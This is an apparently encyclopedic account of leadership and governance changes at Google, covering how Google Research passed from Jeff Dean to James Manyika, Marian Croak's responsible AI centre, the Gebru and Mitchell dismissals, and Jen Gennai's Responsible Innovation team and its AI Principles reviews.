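# Leadership changes in Google Research, Technology &amp; Society

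## How Google Research passed from Jeff Dean to James Manyika

Google Research is Google's organisation for fundamental and applied computer science. Jeff Dean, one of the company's earliest engineers, led it until April 2023, when James Manyika took over and ran it alongside his existing Technology & Society teams. Three other leadership changes in and around Manyika's division are relevant to how Google studies AI's effects on society: Marian Croak's leadership of responsible AI research, Jen Gennai's exit from the Responsible Innovation team (which sat outside the division), and Yossi Matias's appointment as head of Google Research.

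"Responsible AI" is Google's name for work on the fairness, safety and social effects of AI systems. The AI Principles are Google's rules for developing and using AI, published in 2018 and since revised.

### What the division contains

Manyika reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a profile on a website of the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists him as overseeing Google Research, Google Labs, Learning & Sustainability, and Technology & Society.

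Google Research works on AI, computer science, quantum computing and the sciences, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *James M. Manyika*. Matias leads Google Research and reports to Manyika. Google Labs, under Josh Woodward, makes experimental AI products. 9to5Google (2025) reported that these include NotebookLM, which can turn a user's documents into a podcast-like conversation, and Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser.

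The role of Technology & Society is harder to determine from outside. In Nikkei Business' *宇宙に太陽光発電＋データセンター 未来のAI社会を見据えパラダイム変革*, a Google-sponsored interview, its chief technology officer, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, described it as an organisation that studies how to bring AI and other advanced technologies into society safely and ethically. His own work is broader, since he also founded a basic research team, Paradigms of Intelligence, and leads Project Suncatcher, an attempt to put solar-powered data centres into orbit.

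Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that builds the Gemini models, is not part of the division. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run the laboratory since August 2026, reports to Pichai. Manyika's profiles can suggest otherwise, because they credit him with advancing the most ambitious work of both Google and Google DeepMind.

### Manyika's first job at Google

Google hired Manyika in January 2022 from the consulting firm McKinsey, where he had spent nearly 30 years, as Karombo (2022) reported in *Zimbabwean James Manyika to head up Google's tech dept*. He had chaired the firm's think tank, the McKinsey Global Institute, for the last thirteen of those years. Engadget's *Google's new senior VP will explore technology's impact on society* described him as Google's first senior vice-president of technology and society, reporting directly to Pichai.

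Manyika's job was to shape and share Google's views on the future of work, AI, the digital economy, computing and sustainability, working with people inside and outside the company. Consulting.us' *McKinsey partner James Manyika joins Google as head of tech and society* (2022) contrasted this with the "head of social impact" posts at other large technology companies, which lean towards philanthropy. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, praised his insight into "the interplay of technology with our societies, our economies, and our planet". These accounts do not mention running a research laboratory as part of his role.

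Manyika's responsibilities began to grow within about a year. When the Google executive Clay Bavor left in early 2023, Manyika took over the emerging-technology projects Bavor had overseen. Manyika also spoke for the company on AI alongside the people who ran its research. With Dean, Croak, Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, he signed a joint paper on why Google develops AI, in which they looked ahead to the products of "2023 and beyond".

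### The reorganisation of April 2023

Alphabet then had two leading AI research groups. The Brain team, which Dean had co-founded in 2011, was part of Google Research. DeepMind, a London laboratory, was a separate Alphabet unit. On 20 April 2023, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that the two groups would merge into one unit with Hassabis as its chief executive.

The rest of Google Research would report to Manyika. Pichai listed its fields, which ranged from quantum computing and the theory of algorithms to security, health and the climate. The list also included responsible AI, so Croak's centre came under Manyika too. He inherited less than Dean had run because the Brain team was leaving Google Research. Alba and Love (2023) noted in their Bloomberg report, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, that Google Research had produced the transformer,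 the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

Pichai wrote that combining the Brain team and DeepMind into one team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Alba and Love, less kindly, presented the merger as Google's latest effort to keep from falling behind in AI. Neither account explains why Manyika was chosen to run what was left, and Pichai gave no reason in his announcement. There had been some preparation for the handover, since Hassabis (2023) wrote in his own note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months".

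Dean's change of role can be interpreted in more than one way. Google's blog had given his title as "Senior Fellow and SVP, Google Research and AI", which still appears on its *Jeff Dean* author page. Pichai now announced that Dean would "take on the elevated role of Google's Chief Scientist", serving both Google Research and Google DeepMind and reporting to Pichai. Dean would help set the direction of AI research and lead the company's most important technical AI projects, starting with a series of multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text.

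Bloomberg described the same move as Dean leaving management. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that he would no longer oversee large teams. Both asked for anonymity because they were not authorized to discuss internal matters.

Pichai's own announcement supports the two anonymous sources, whose word alone would ordinarily be thin evidence for a claim about someone as senior as Dean. Hassabis received the Brain team and Manyika received the rest of Google Research, which left Dean no organisation to manage. Pichai assigned Dean projects and a say over direction, but mentioned no staff. The two accounts are therefore compatible. "Elevated" fairly describes the reach of Dean's new post, which spanned two organisations, but it leaves out the loss of his teams.

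The post gave Dean substantial technical responsibility. The multimodal models became Gemini, and in July 2026 Dean still described himself on his Google Research page, *Jeffrey Dean*, as one of the leaders of that effort. Yet his authority over research direction was limited from the start. Hassabis created a scientific board to oversee Google DeepMind's research and put Kavukcuoglu in charge of it. Dean was one of five people who would decide its membership.

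Prabhakar Raghavan made a similar move eighteen months later, in October 2024, when he gave up the division that contained Search and advertising to become Google's chief technologist. In that role he would give technical direction and work closely with Pichai. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) called the move "a big leap in his own career" and wrote that Raghavan had decided on it himself. Pichai wrote nothing about Dean's wishes in 2023, and Bloomberg's sources did not address them either. It remains unknown whether Dean asked to stop managing or agreed to it because the merger left room for only one chief executive.

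### Google Labs and Josh Woodward's second job

By April 2024 Manyika's remit had grown again to include Labs. In *Building for our AI future*, a note to staff, Pichai referred to Manyika's role "across Research and Tech & Society and Labs" and confirmed Matias as the leader of Google Research under him. It is unclear when Manyika took on Labs. It may have come with Bavor's projects in early 2023, but Alba and Love did not list those.

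A year later, Woodward, the head of Labs, took a second job in another part of the company. On 2 April 2025 he replaced Sissie Hsiao, who stepped down as leader of the Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot. Pichai had moved the app's team from the Search and advertising division to Google DeepMind, under Hassabis, in October 2024. Hassabis told staff that Woodward would remain head of Google Labs, according to memos described in *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* (Albergotti, 2025).

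So Woodward worked on the app within Hassabis's organisation. The memos, as Albergotti described them, named no new superior for him at Labs, and later evidence suggests that he still reported to Manyika there. In late August 2026, Google's *Featured authors* page, which lists senior executives who write for the company blog, still included "Labs" in Manyika's title, and the ITU profile still described him as leading it.

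The same Google page lists Woodward as vice-president for Google Labs, the Gemini app and AI Studio, a tool for software developers. AI Studio's team is also part of Google DeepMind. Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google's DeepMind for faster progress* reported that it moved there with the developers of the Gemini programming interface. Two of Woodward's three responsibilities are therefore in Google DeepMind, and Labs is in another division. He most likely answers to Manyika for Labs and to the head of Google DeepMind for the rest, though Google has not said so in any of these announcements. It is also possible that Manyika oversees Labs mainly in name. In an August 2026 message to staff, Hassabis counted "Josh" among Google DeepMind's executives, and running a flagship consumer product may leave Woodward limited time for experiments elsewhere.

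### Dean's departure in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Dean announced that the next day would be his last at Google after 27 years. In his posts, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, he recalled joining a company of 25 people. He was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit). Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the new company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three colleagues went with him: Sanjay Ghemawat, his longtime collaborator; Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at Google DeepMind; and Quoc Le, a co-founder of the Brain team.

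The terms of the split were friendly. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with cloud computing, and the two companies plan to collaborate on a research framework for machine-learning systems. Dean told the *New York Times* that outside a public company his team might make decisions against its own purest financial interests, which Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* interpreted as a sign that he wanted more freedom to pursue scientific discovery.

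Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind on the same day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. A Google spokesperson told reporters that Dean's exit and Hassabis's move were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Many outsiders still saw them together as evidence of trouble at Google, whose next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late and whose researchers had been leaving for rival laboratories.

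The reshuffle also left Google DeepMind with a leader of the same grade as Manyika, since Kavukcuoglu does not have the chief executive title that Hassabis held. Axios reported that some DeepMind employees saw the lesser title as a further loss of influence for a unit that was once independent. This does not mean that Google Research gained influence. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis addressed their memos to Google DeepMind's staff and did not mention Manyika, Matias or Google Research, even though Dean had been chief scientist of both units. Because the memos concerned another unit, the omission is weak evidence of anything beyond the absence of an announced change.

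This leaves a gap in the organisation chart. Pichai did not describe a succession, although *Google Chief Scientist Who Helped Build Modern Search And AI Steps Away* (Montti, 2026) presented Hassabis as Dean's replacement as chief scientist. Dean was chief scientist of Google, with explicit duties to Google Research and Google DeepMind. Hassabis's title is at Alphabet, and Pichai listed his duties as shaping the future of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) and advising Google DeepMind on models and research. The spokesperson's statement that the two moves were unconnected also counts against Montti's reading.

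Google Research therefore appears to have no chief scientist of its own. Pichai named no one to succeed Dean in that post, and Google Research's *Yossi Matias* profile, as it stood on 1 December 2026, lists its leader's titles as vice-president, head and general manager. Google may have filled the post without announcing it, or may regard Hassabis's Alphabet-wide title as covering it. It may equally have let the post lapse, since it created Dean's role to span Google Research and Google DeepMind when the Brain team was moving from the first to the second.

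Manyika has kept his position through these changes. In late August 2026, Google gave his title as "SVP, Research, Labs, Technology & Society", as did Nuwer (2026) in *James Manyika*, an interview published that June. The ITU profile calls him "President" for the same four areas. This does not necessarily mean he was promoted, because the American Academy of Arts and Sciences uses both titles at once, giving senior vice-president as his rank and president as his function. Senior vice-president is the safer description, because Google lists him that way on the same page where it gives the title of president to Walker and to Ruth Porat, its chief investment officer.

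## Marian Croak and responsible AI research

In February 2021, Google created the responsible AI centre that would pass to Manyika in April 2023, and put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge. The centre took in the Ethical AI team, which studied the harms AI systems can cause. The team was then in open conflict with its management because one of its two leaders had just left in a dispute and Google was investigating the other.

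### Timnit Gebru's exit

Timnit Gebru led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She had become known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes on white men. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI system that now runs chatbots. They warned, among other things, that text gathered from across the internet would bring racist and sexist language into the training data.

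Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced an email from each side. Gebru wrote to an internal mailing list for women in the Brain team and their allies. She said her manager's manager had called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Nobody would tell her who had objected to it, and her own manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document. She also urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nothing came of them.

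Dean told staff on 3 December 2020 that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it left out newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru responded by setting conditions for staying, including being given the names of everyone consulted, and wrote that she would otherwise leave and work out an end date. Dean said Google respected "her decision to resign".

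Gebru had already announced on Twitter on 2 December that Dean had fired her, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote in a post quoted by Information Age. She had asked for conditions and planned to discuss them after her holiday.

The email with her conditions is not among those that Platformer published, so its wording is known only from the two sides' descriptions. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quoted a reply from Megan Kacholia, the executive who had rejected the paper together with Dean. Kacholia told Gebru that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed, because her message to the mailing list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the date and gave her conduct as the reason. That is closer to a dismissal than to an ordinary resignation,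 though Google has always disputed the word.

### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell kept her post after Gebru left. In January 2021 Google cut off Mitchell's access to its corporate network. Gebru made this public, and Fortune (2021) then reported it. Google said its security software had detected Mitchell removing large amounts of data and had automatically suspended her account. Mitchell said she had used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru.

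Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. In a statement to reporters, it accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) added context that the statement left out. Mitchell had publicly blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's exit, and she belonged to the new Alphabet Workers Union, which had said in January that it feared Google was retaliating against her.

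Both sides agree that Mitchell searched or copied company data in bulk, but they disagree about what she took and whether her motive excused it. Google has not published a list of the files, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was.

Google dismissed Mitchell one day after announcing Croak's appointment. Bloomberg reported the reorganisation on the evening of Wednesday 17 February, and Google announced it on Thursday. On Friday, Dean sent staff a memo about the Gebru inquiry. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) noted that Mitchell was still an employee when the memo went out, so Google must have dismissed her later that day. The investigation of Mitchell had begun about a month before Croak took charge, and it is unknown whether Croak had any say in its outcome.

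### The appointment of 18 February 2021

Croak came to the job as a network engineer. She started at Bell Labs in 1982 and became a leading developer of voice over IP, which carries phone calls over the internet. At AT&T, she eventually oversaw more than 2,000 engineers and computer scientists. After moving to Google in 2014, she worked on bringing public Wi-Fi to India's railway stations and on site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running.

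Axios said that none of Croak's research related directly to ethical AI. That seems right, although her doctorate was in social psychology and quantitative analysis, and her dissertation dealt with the social causes of bias between groups. She had also run large technical organisations, which few researchers in AI ethics had done.

Croak's new unit, the Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise, was part of Google Research, and she reported to Dean. It combined the Ethical AI team with teams working on fairness in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and with engineers who built fairness tools. Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* (2021), citing Reuters, put the total at ten teams.

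Google announced the change in *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), an interview by one of its own managers that presented the centre as a new project Croak had created herself. Croak said she wanted researchers and engineers to develop frameworks, software and working practices together, and to share the results outside the company. According to VentureBeat, the centre would also examine AI systems that Google was designing or already using, and work with product groups to reduce possible harms.

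Much of the interview was about conflict. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Croak asked. She hoped people in the field could argue "in a more diplomatic way". She compared the task to her work on internet telephony, where she had to get fast-moving internet specialists and methodical telephone engineers to cooperate.

In Bloomberg's blunter account, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, Grant and Bass (2021) described the reorganisation as an attempt to stabilise the groups "after months of chaos". The phrase was the reporters' own, but they had good grounds for it. A few days after Gebru's exit, Google had asked Croak to moderate when Dean and Kacholia met with researchers and the company's Black employee network. The reorganisation also moved these researchers away from Kacholia, after a group of Google's AI researchers had demanded changes of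 leadership in December.

Google's interview with Croak does not name Gebru or Mitchell, or mention any dispute between Google and its staff. The disagreements Croak talks about are those of a young academic field. She was more direct in private, reportedly telling employees that day that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate.

If Google meant the appointment to calm the Ethical AI team, it handled the announcement badly. Several members learned from Bloomberg's article that Croak would be their new boss, and one complained of being among the last to know. Gebru, who had admired Croak and confided in her, said it was "incredibly hurtful" to see Croak legitimize what Dean and his subordinates had done.

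### Changes to research review and staff exits

Dean's memo of 19 February closed the inquiry into Gebru's exit, but Google did not release the findings. Dean wrote that the company "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity" and apologised to staff, though not to Gebru directly, as NDTV reported. He promised a simpler process for publishing research and new procedures for sensitive departures. Google would also partly tie the pay of vice-presidents and above to diversity goals.

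The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* quotes Gebru as saying that Google was now doing some of the things she had presumably lost her job for requesting, "without holding anyone accountable for their actions".

Google reported on these promises in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). It had changed research review "to increase consistency and transparency", assigned human resources specialists to review certain sensitive exits, and more than doubled the size of its employee retention team. It introduced the list with the words "after a prominent researcher left Google", identifying the cause without naming Gebru or conceding that it had dismissed her.

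The claim about research review is hard to check because Google did not describe the new rules. In Emerging Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Alex Hanna, a former senior researcher on the Ethical AI team, called the review process "arbitrary" and said a paper's reception depended heavily on who reviewed it. Hanna had left in February 2022, after Google published its update. When asked, Google declined to say whether it had changed the process, although it had already announced the change in its own report.

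### Size and authority of the centre

In May 2021 Croak said she would double her team to 200 researchers, and that Pichai had promised more money for evaluating code and products. Mickle (2021) gave the timetable only as "the coming years" in *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*. In its 2021 update, Google described the team as still "growing to 200 experts". A year after Croak's announcement, Google declined to give Emerging Tech Brew staff or funding figures. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", while Croak said her teams were still growing. It remains unknown whether the centre reached 200.

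By then Google called the organisation Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product, said that having one set of leaders made the work more visible to top management and agreement on goals easier for teams. As an example, she mentioned model cards, short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it performs. Her organisation was building tools to produce them more automatically.

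Other staff thought the centre lacked power. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there whom Google placed on leave that month, said product groups such as Search and advertising did not have to get ethics reviews from it. His colleagues had to persuade these groups that ethics would improve the product, he said, and if that failed, the product went ahead anyway. He still thought Google was heading in the right direction overall, and he named YouTube and Safe Search as teams that asked for help. Dylan Baker, who had left with Hanna, saw a push to limit the work to research, without concrete changes to products.

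Their accounts are credible because they fit the centre's place in the company. The centre was part of a research organisation, and other bodies, including Gennai's Responsible Innovation team, formally reviewed projects against the AI Principles. Croak could offer product groups expertise, but there is no sign that she could stop a launch.

### The work of 2022

In *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, Croak (2023) reviewed the centre's 2022 output, which included basic research on why models fail. Her researchers showed that a model can do well in the conditions it was trained for but be unreliable or unfair elsewhere because it has learned an accidental pattern. In medical diagnosis, for example, a model may rely on a patient's age as a shortcut instead of signs of disease.

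Google and the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk released the Monk Skin Tone Scale, ten shades meant to better represent the world's range of skin tones, and Google began building it into its services. The centre's language research also went into SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results. Researchers taught the filter to ignore details such as a person's ethnicity by using examples in which those details were changed. Croak reported that this cut unexpected shocking results by 30%.

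For outside developers, the centre released Data Cards, which document where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for. It also released a software library that trains classifiers to treat sentences alike when they differ only in the identity mentioned. Without such training, a filter for toxic comments might accept "I am a man" but flag "I am a lesbian".

Large language models had become a main concern by then. VentureBeat noted in 2021 that Croak did not mention them in her first video, even though they were the subject of Gebru's paper. In the 2022 review, she mentioned them in the opening lines and wrote that the centre had prepared documentation, benchmarks and analyses of social impact for several of Google's large models, including the language model PaLM and the image generator Imagen.

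The review shows a productive research group with some influence on products. The clearest measured effect in it is the 30% figure, which comes from Google. Croak described no case of her centre delaying or blocking a release. This fits Lemoine's description, although a company would not normally publicize such a case in a research summary.

### The transfer to Google DeepMind in April 2024

The centre had been in Manyika's division for about a year when Google ended the arrangement. In his April 2024 note to staff, Pichai announced that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said this would make responsibility clearer at each stage of development. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of its services.

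Google's reason is plausible. In the same note Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, so researchers who stayed behind would have been in a different organisation from most of the models they were supposed to study. The transfer may also have eased the problem Lemoine described, since it brought the researchers closer to the engineers whose decisions they wanted to influence. But they now answered to the executive responsible for delivering Gemini. Baker had warned in 2022 that money and reorganisations did not address the power Google's management had over its ethics researchers, and the transfer left that power unchanged.

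### Croak's position in 2026

It is not clear whether Croak moved with her teams. Pichai did not name her in the note. Google's *Jamila Smith-Loud*, a speaker page for its developer conference the following month, still listed a manager under "Responsible AI - Google Research", but the page may have been written before the transfer took effect.

NCWIT, an American organisation that promotes women in computing, gives Croak's job title as "Vice President of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML" (machine learning) in *Marian Rogers Croak*. "Foundational ML and algorithms" was one of the three fields that Pichai left with Google Research in April 2024. If the title is correct, Croak probably stayed in Manyika's division with different teams, while most of the responsible AI work went to Google DeepMind.

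Other sources contradict it. Google's *Marian Croak*, her author page on the company blog, still lists her as "VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology", but the page is undated and its featured article looks back at 2022. Two more recent sources also give this older title as her current one. NCWIT (2026) used it when announcing an award to her, contradicting its own profile of her, and TIME's *Marian Croak* (2026) used it on 27 August in the magazine's list of influential people in AI.

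The date of any change in Croak's title is unknown. She signed her review with the older title in January 2023. The NCWIT profile, which uses the newer one, mentions awards from 2026, so it was written or updated that year, at least three years after the review. The profile goes straight from her site reliability work to the newer title without mentioning responsible AI, which suggests that its author regarded the two titles as names for one continuous job.

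The best source on Croak's current work is her TIME profile, for which Chris Stokel-Walker interviewed her. She leads work on responsible and human-centred AI, and wants companies to compare models by how users feel about them, how well they understand different cultures and whether their value lasts, as well as by technical benchmarks. Stokel-Walker writes that research on these measures already informs Google's models. He does not say which part of Google she works in, so it is unclear whether she reports to Matias and Manyika or to Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind.

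## Jen Gennai and the Responsible Innovation team

Jen Gennai founded the Responsible Innovation team to check Google projects against the AI Principles. The team was not part of Manyika's division. In its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, Google said it had expanded the team and recently moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which covers the whole company. That office was in Kent Walker's global affairs organisation, according to BTW Media, a technology news site. Machine Learning Week's speaker page for Gennai likewise gave her title as "Head of Responsible Innovation, Global Affairs".

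### Gennai's route to the job

Gennai came from Trust and Safety, where she led user research. Stanford Law School, which hosted her as a speaker, dates her work on algorithmic fairness at Google to 2014 and credits her with founding an "Ethical ML" (machine learning) team there. Her degree is in management and information systems, not computer science, and she once expected to work for environmental charities.

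In *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), a joint interview with Croak on Google's blog, Gennai said that her superiors wanted a company-wide group to work on the social benefits of AI in 2016, that she joined the people writing the AI Principles in 2017, and that she founded Responsible Innovation in 2018. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* instead traces the team to controversies such as the employee protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. By Gennai's dates, the principles were being drafted before the team existed, but the protests may still have led Google to set up a permanent body to enforce them.

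In HubSpot's interview series *Name Dropping*, Gennai said she avoided calling her group the "ethics" team because people disagree about what is ethical, and the word might imply that colleagues elsewhere were behaving unethically. Her staff included social scientists, human rights specialists, lawyers and former diplomats, some of them part-time.

Jana, who worked for Gennai, said Croak's group did technical research and Gennai's handled operations and governance. Gennai's team wrote company policy, ran the review process and assessed individual projects.

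The two groups' work overlapped on a dataset that Google's Translate researchers had built to study gender bias. Three members of Gennai's team, including Jana, reviewed it against the AI Principles and recommended publishing a data card with it. A designer on Croak's team then helped create the card.

### How an AI Principles review worked

Product and research teams requested reviews through an internal website. Reviewers checked each project against the seven objectives then in the AI Principles, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. They also checked whether it fell into any of four kinds of applications Google had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

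Google defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. It asked reviewers to consider how much risk a project would carry without safeguards, and then to match each risk with a way to reduce it. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching. For example, a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease might raise fairness or privacy concerns, but holding it back could leave patients without a useful service.

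Google listed three possible outcomes: approval, approval with recommendations, or a broader rework of the project. Most projects could launch if their teams followed the reviewers' suggestions. The list did not include refusal, although Google could presumably refuse projects in the four forbidden areas. A complicated project could go through the process many times, and LaMDA, a language model for conversation, had eleven reviews.

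Google's longest example in the 2022 update concerns Parti and Imagen, two models that generate images from text. Reviewers saw that letting users freely generate images of people could produce deepfakes, pornography, violent scenes and harmful stereotypes. Google therefore blocked all images of people, even in internal tests.

Employees testing the models were disappointed, especially since rival systems could already generate people. To find a narrower restriction, the researchers generated 20,000 images of human faces and tested whether an existing classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, could pick out the photorealistic ones. The classifier worked well, so Google relaxed the rule to let the models show people as long as no face looked like a photograph of a real person.

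This reduced the danger of deepfakes but did not address stereotyping. In preliminary tests, Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and to portray professions according to Western gender stereotypes. Its images were also worse when they included people. Google decided not to release the model publicly at that stage.

Google chose to publish this case, so it doesn't indicate how often reviewers got their way. In this case, the review process restricted a model and contributed to a decision to withhold it. Commercial considerations also arose early, when the first restriction came under pressure because competitors had none.

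A year later, in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google described weighing the risk of deepfakes and misinformation from photorealistic images of people against the benefit to small businesses and creators who need high-quality pictures. It decided to go further than before and make the technology available, with strict testing and safety filters.

It is unclear to what extent teams could avoid a review. Digital Watch reported that most teams did not have to consult Responsible Innovation, though Gennai urged them to come early. But Google wrote in the 2023 update that it reviewed all generative AI projects. These statements could both be true if review was mandatory only for generative AI, or if a product group's own reviewers could carry it out. Google Cloud, the hardware group and the health group already had customised processes.

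### More than 500 reviews in 2023

Google conducted more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, more than double the number in 2022. Most dealt with moving generative AI models from research into products and features. Digital Watch lists the Bard chatbot, the forerunner of the Gemini app, among the projects reviewed.

The central team had about 30 people. If it handled all 500 reviews itself, each person had roughly 17, on top of training courses and policy work. Volunteers helped with testing. In 2022 they included 423 "Principles Pioneers", who spent part of their working week looking for fairness and human rights problems in Google's AI products.

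Google responded to the growing load by spreading the work. In the 2023 update, Google wrote that it was "increasingly integrating" AI reviews into Enterprise Risk Management, its company-wide system for tracking risks, and working to distribute many of the AI Principles operations across different functions. Early product designs would go through a common pre-launch process that checked them against the AI Principles, existing law, expected legislation and technical standards.

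There was a practical case for this. The European Union had just reached political agreement on its AI Act, and a company that must show regulators how it controls risk has reason to keep its records in one system. The drawback is that a product can satisfy every current law and still be a bad idea, and reviewers who mainly check legal requirements may have less time to raise ethical objections.

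### The break-up of the team in January 2024

In January 2024, Gennai left her role as head of Responsible Innovation and Google split up the team. *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (Chen, 2024) reported that about 10% of the staff would remain while 90% moved to Trust and Safety. The team had about 30 people, so that left roughly three. As far as is known, Google laid no one off.

Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist on AI Principles ethics, left the same month. She went to Salesforce, a business software company, as a director of responsible AI products, according to her LinkedIn profile. She declined to comment, and Gennai did not respond to calls.

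The published accounts of these events share the same figures and much of the same detail, and appear to rest on one original report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In his April 2024 note, Pichai mentioned the transfer of responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, which confirms the general direction, though he did not name Gennai's team or give numbers. He added that Google was investing more there in testing and evaluating AI.

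Employees doubted that Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, which Pichai had just listed among the company's priorities for 2024. They did not know who would carry out future AI Principles reviews. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said the work would continue and be stronger, and that joining it to an established trust and safety operation would help Google extend it across the company. He would not explain how the reviews would work. Hundreds of other people at Google worked on overseeing AI, but Responsible Innovation had been the most prominent group, and its remit covered all the core services.

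The 2023 update shows that Google was already planning to distribute the team's work around the end of 2023, so it probably intended some reorganisation whether or not Gennai stayed. That makes it less likely that the split was a response to her departure, as BTW Media presented it. Her exit may have brought the reorganisation forward, or the plan may have prompted her exit. Neither she nor Google has publicly confirmed which.

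Trust and Safety was a reasonable team for the staff to join, because Gennai had begun her fairness work there and the team had experience enforcing rules in live products. Digital Watch places Trust and Safety within global affairs too, which would mean the staff changed teams without leaving Walker's organisation.

However, the function was under strain. ITPro Today's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety*, a Bloomberg report from March 2024, described job cuts in trust and safety while staff there struggled with the fallout from Gemini's historically inaccurate images of people. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the cuts spared those working directly on Gemini. Google said it had long planned the cuts and was investing in its priorities. Still, without staffing figures, the cuts make Gabriel's claim of a stronger operation harder to accept.

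### When Gennai left Google

After leaving the team, Gennai may have first moved to another job at Google. *Google Restructures AI Ethics Oversight Amidst Concerns*, a weak source that retells the same events, reported that her LinkedIn profile then listed her as an AI ethics and compliance adviser at the company.

re:publica (2024), a festival held in Berlin in late May, still introduced Gennai as leading Responsible Innovation and said she had been at Google for 16 years. But Google's *Jen Gennai*, a speaker page for its developer conference, had credited her with 15 years in 2022. The Berlin biography was therefore probably about a year old, and cannot establish that she still worked at Google in May 2024.

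The earliest dated sign that Gennai had a new employer is from 9 April 2025, when Leading Transformational Change's podcast episode *Jen Gennai* (2025) linked to the website of T3. T3 is a London consultancy that tests and assesses AI systems for companies, including large technology firms. She most likely left Google between January 2024 and that date. No more exact date is public, and her reasons are unknown.

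Compliance Week's *Boards eager for AI adoption, but governance lags* describes Gennai as a partner at T3 and its head of responsible AI and AI risk management. At the publication's conference, she described a "massive" surge of interest in AI among company boards, without enough governance to match. In a 2026 episode of the podcast Product Rising, she argued that work on rules and regulation was advancing, but too few people were studying how AI changes the way humans think, learn and communicate.

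### How Google reviews AI launches now

Google published *End-to-end responsibility*, its first major paper on the subject after the reorganisation, in May 2024, with a foreword by Laurie Richardson, vice-president for Trust and Safety. In it, Google described assessing risk twice, once for the model and again when a team builds it into a product. The second assessment matters because one model can serve many purposes, and a risk that is small in a laboratory may be serious in a product for children.

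The *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) set out the requirements in more detail. Developers of a model must filter its training data, test its performance and compliance with policy, and document how they trained it. Requirements for a product depend on what it does and who will use it. If it generates audio or video, for instance, it must mark the output with a tool such as SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Executives with expertise in responsible AI then examine the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch the product, and further checks follow.

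Google changed the standard at the same time. In *Responsible AI*, a February 2025 blog post, it replaced the old objectives with three broad commitments: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The revision removed the pledges not to work on weapons or surveillance, as *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* pointed out. Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to proceed only where benefits substantially outweigh risks.

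The revision required reviewers to judge each case instead of applying fixed prohibitions. In 2022 Gennai's team was piloting a detailed procedure for applying the surveillance pledge. Reviewers had to consider a system's purpose, then who would use it, and finally which safeguards it needed, such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces. Reviewers could still use much of that reasoning after the revision, but they can no longer cite the pledge as a reason to refuse.

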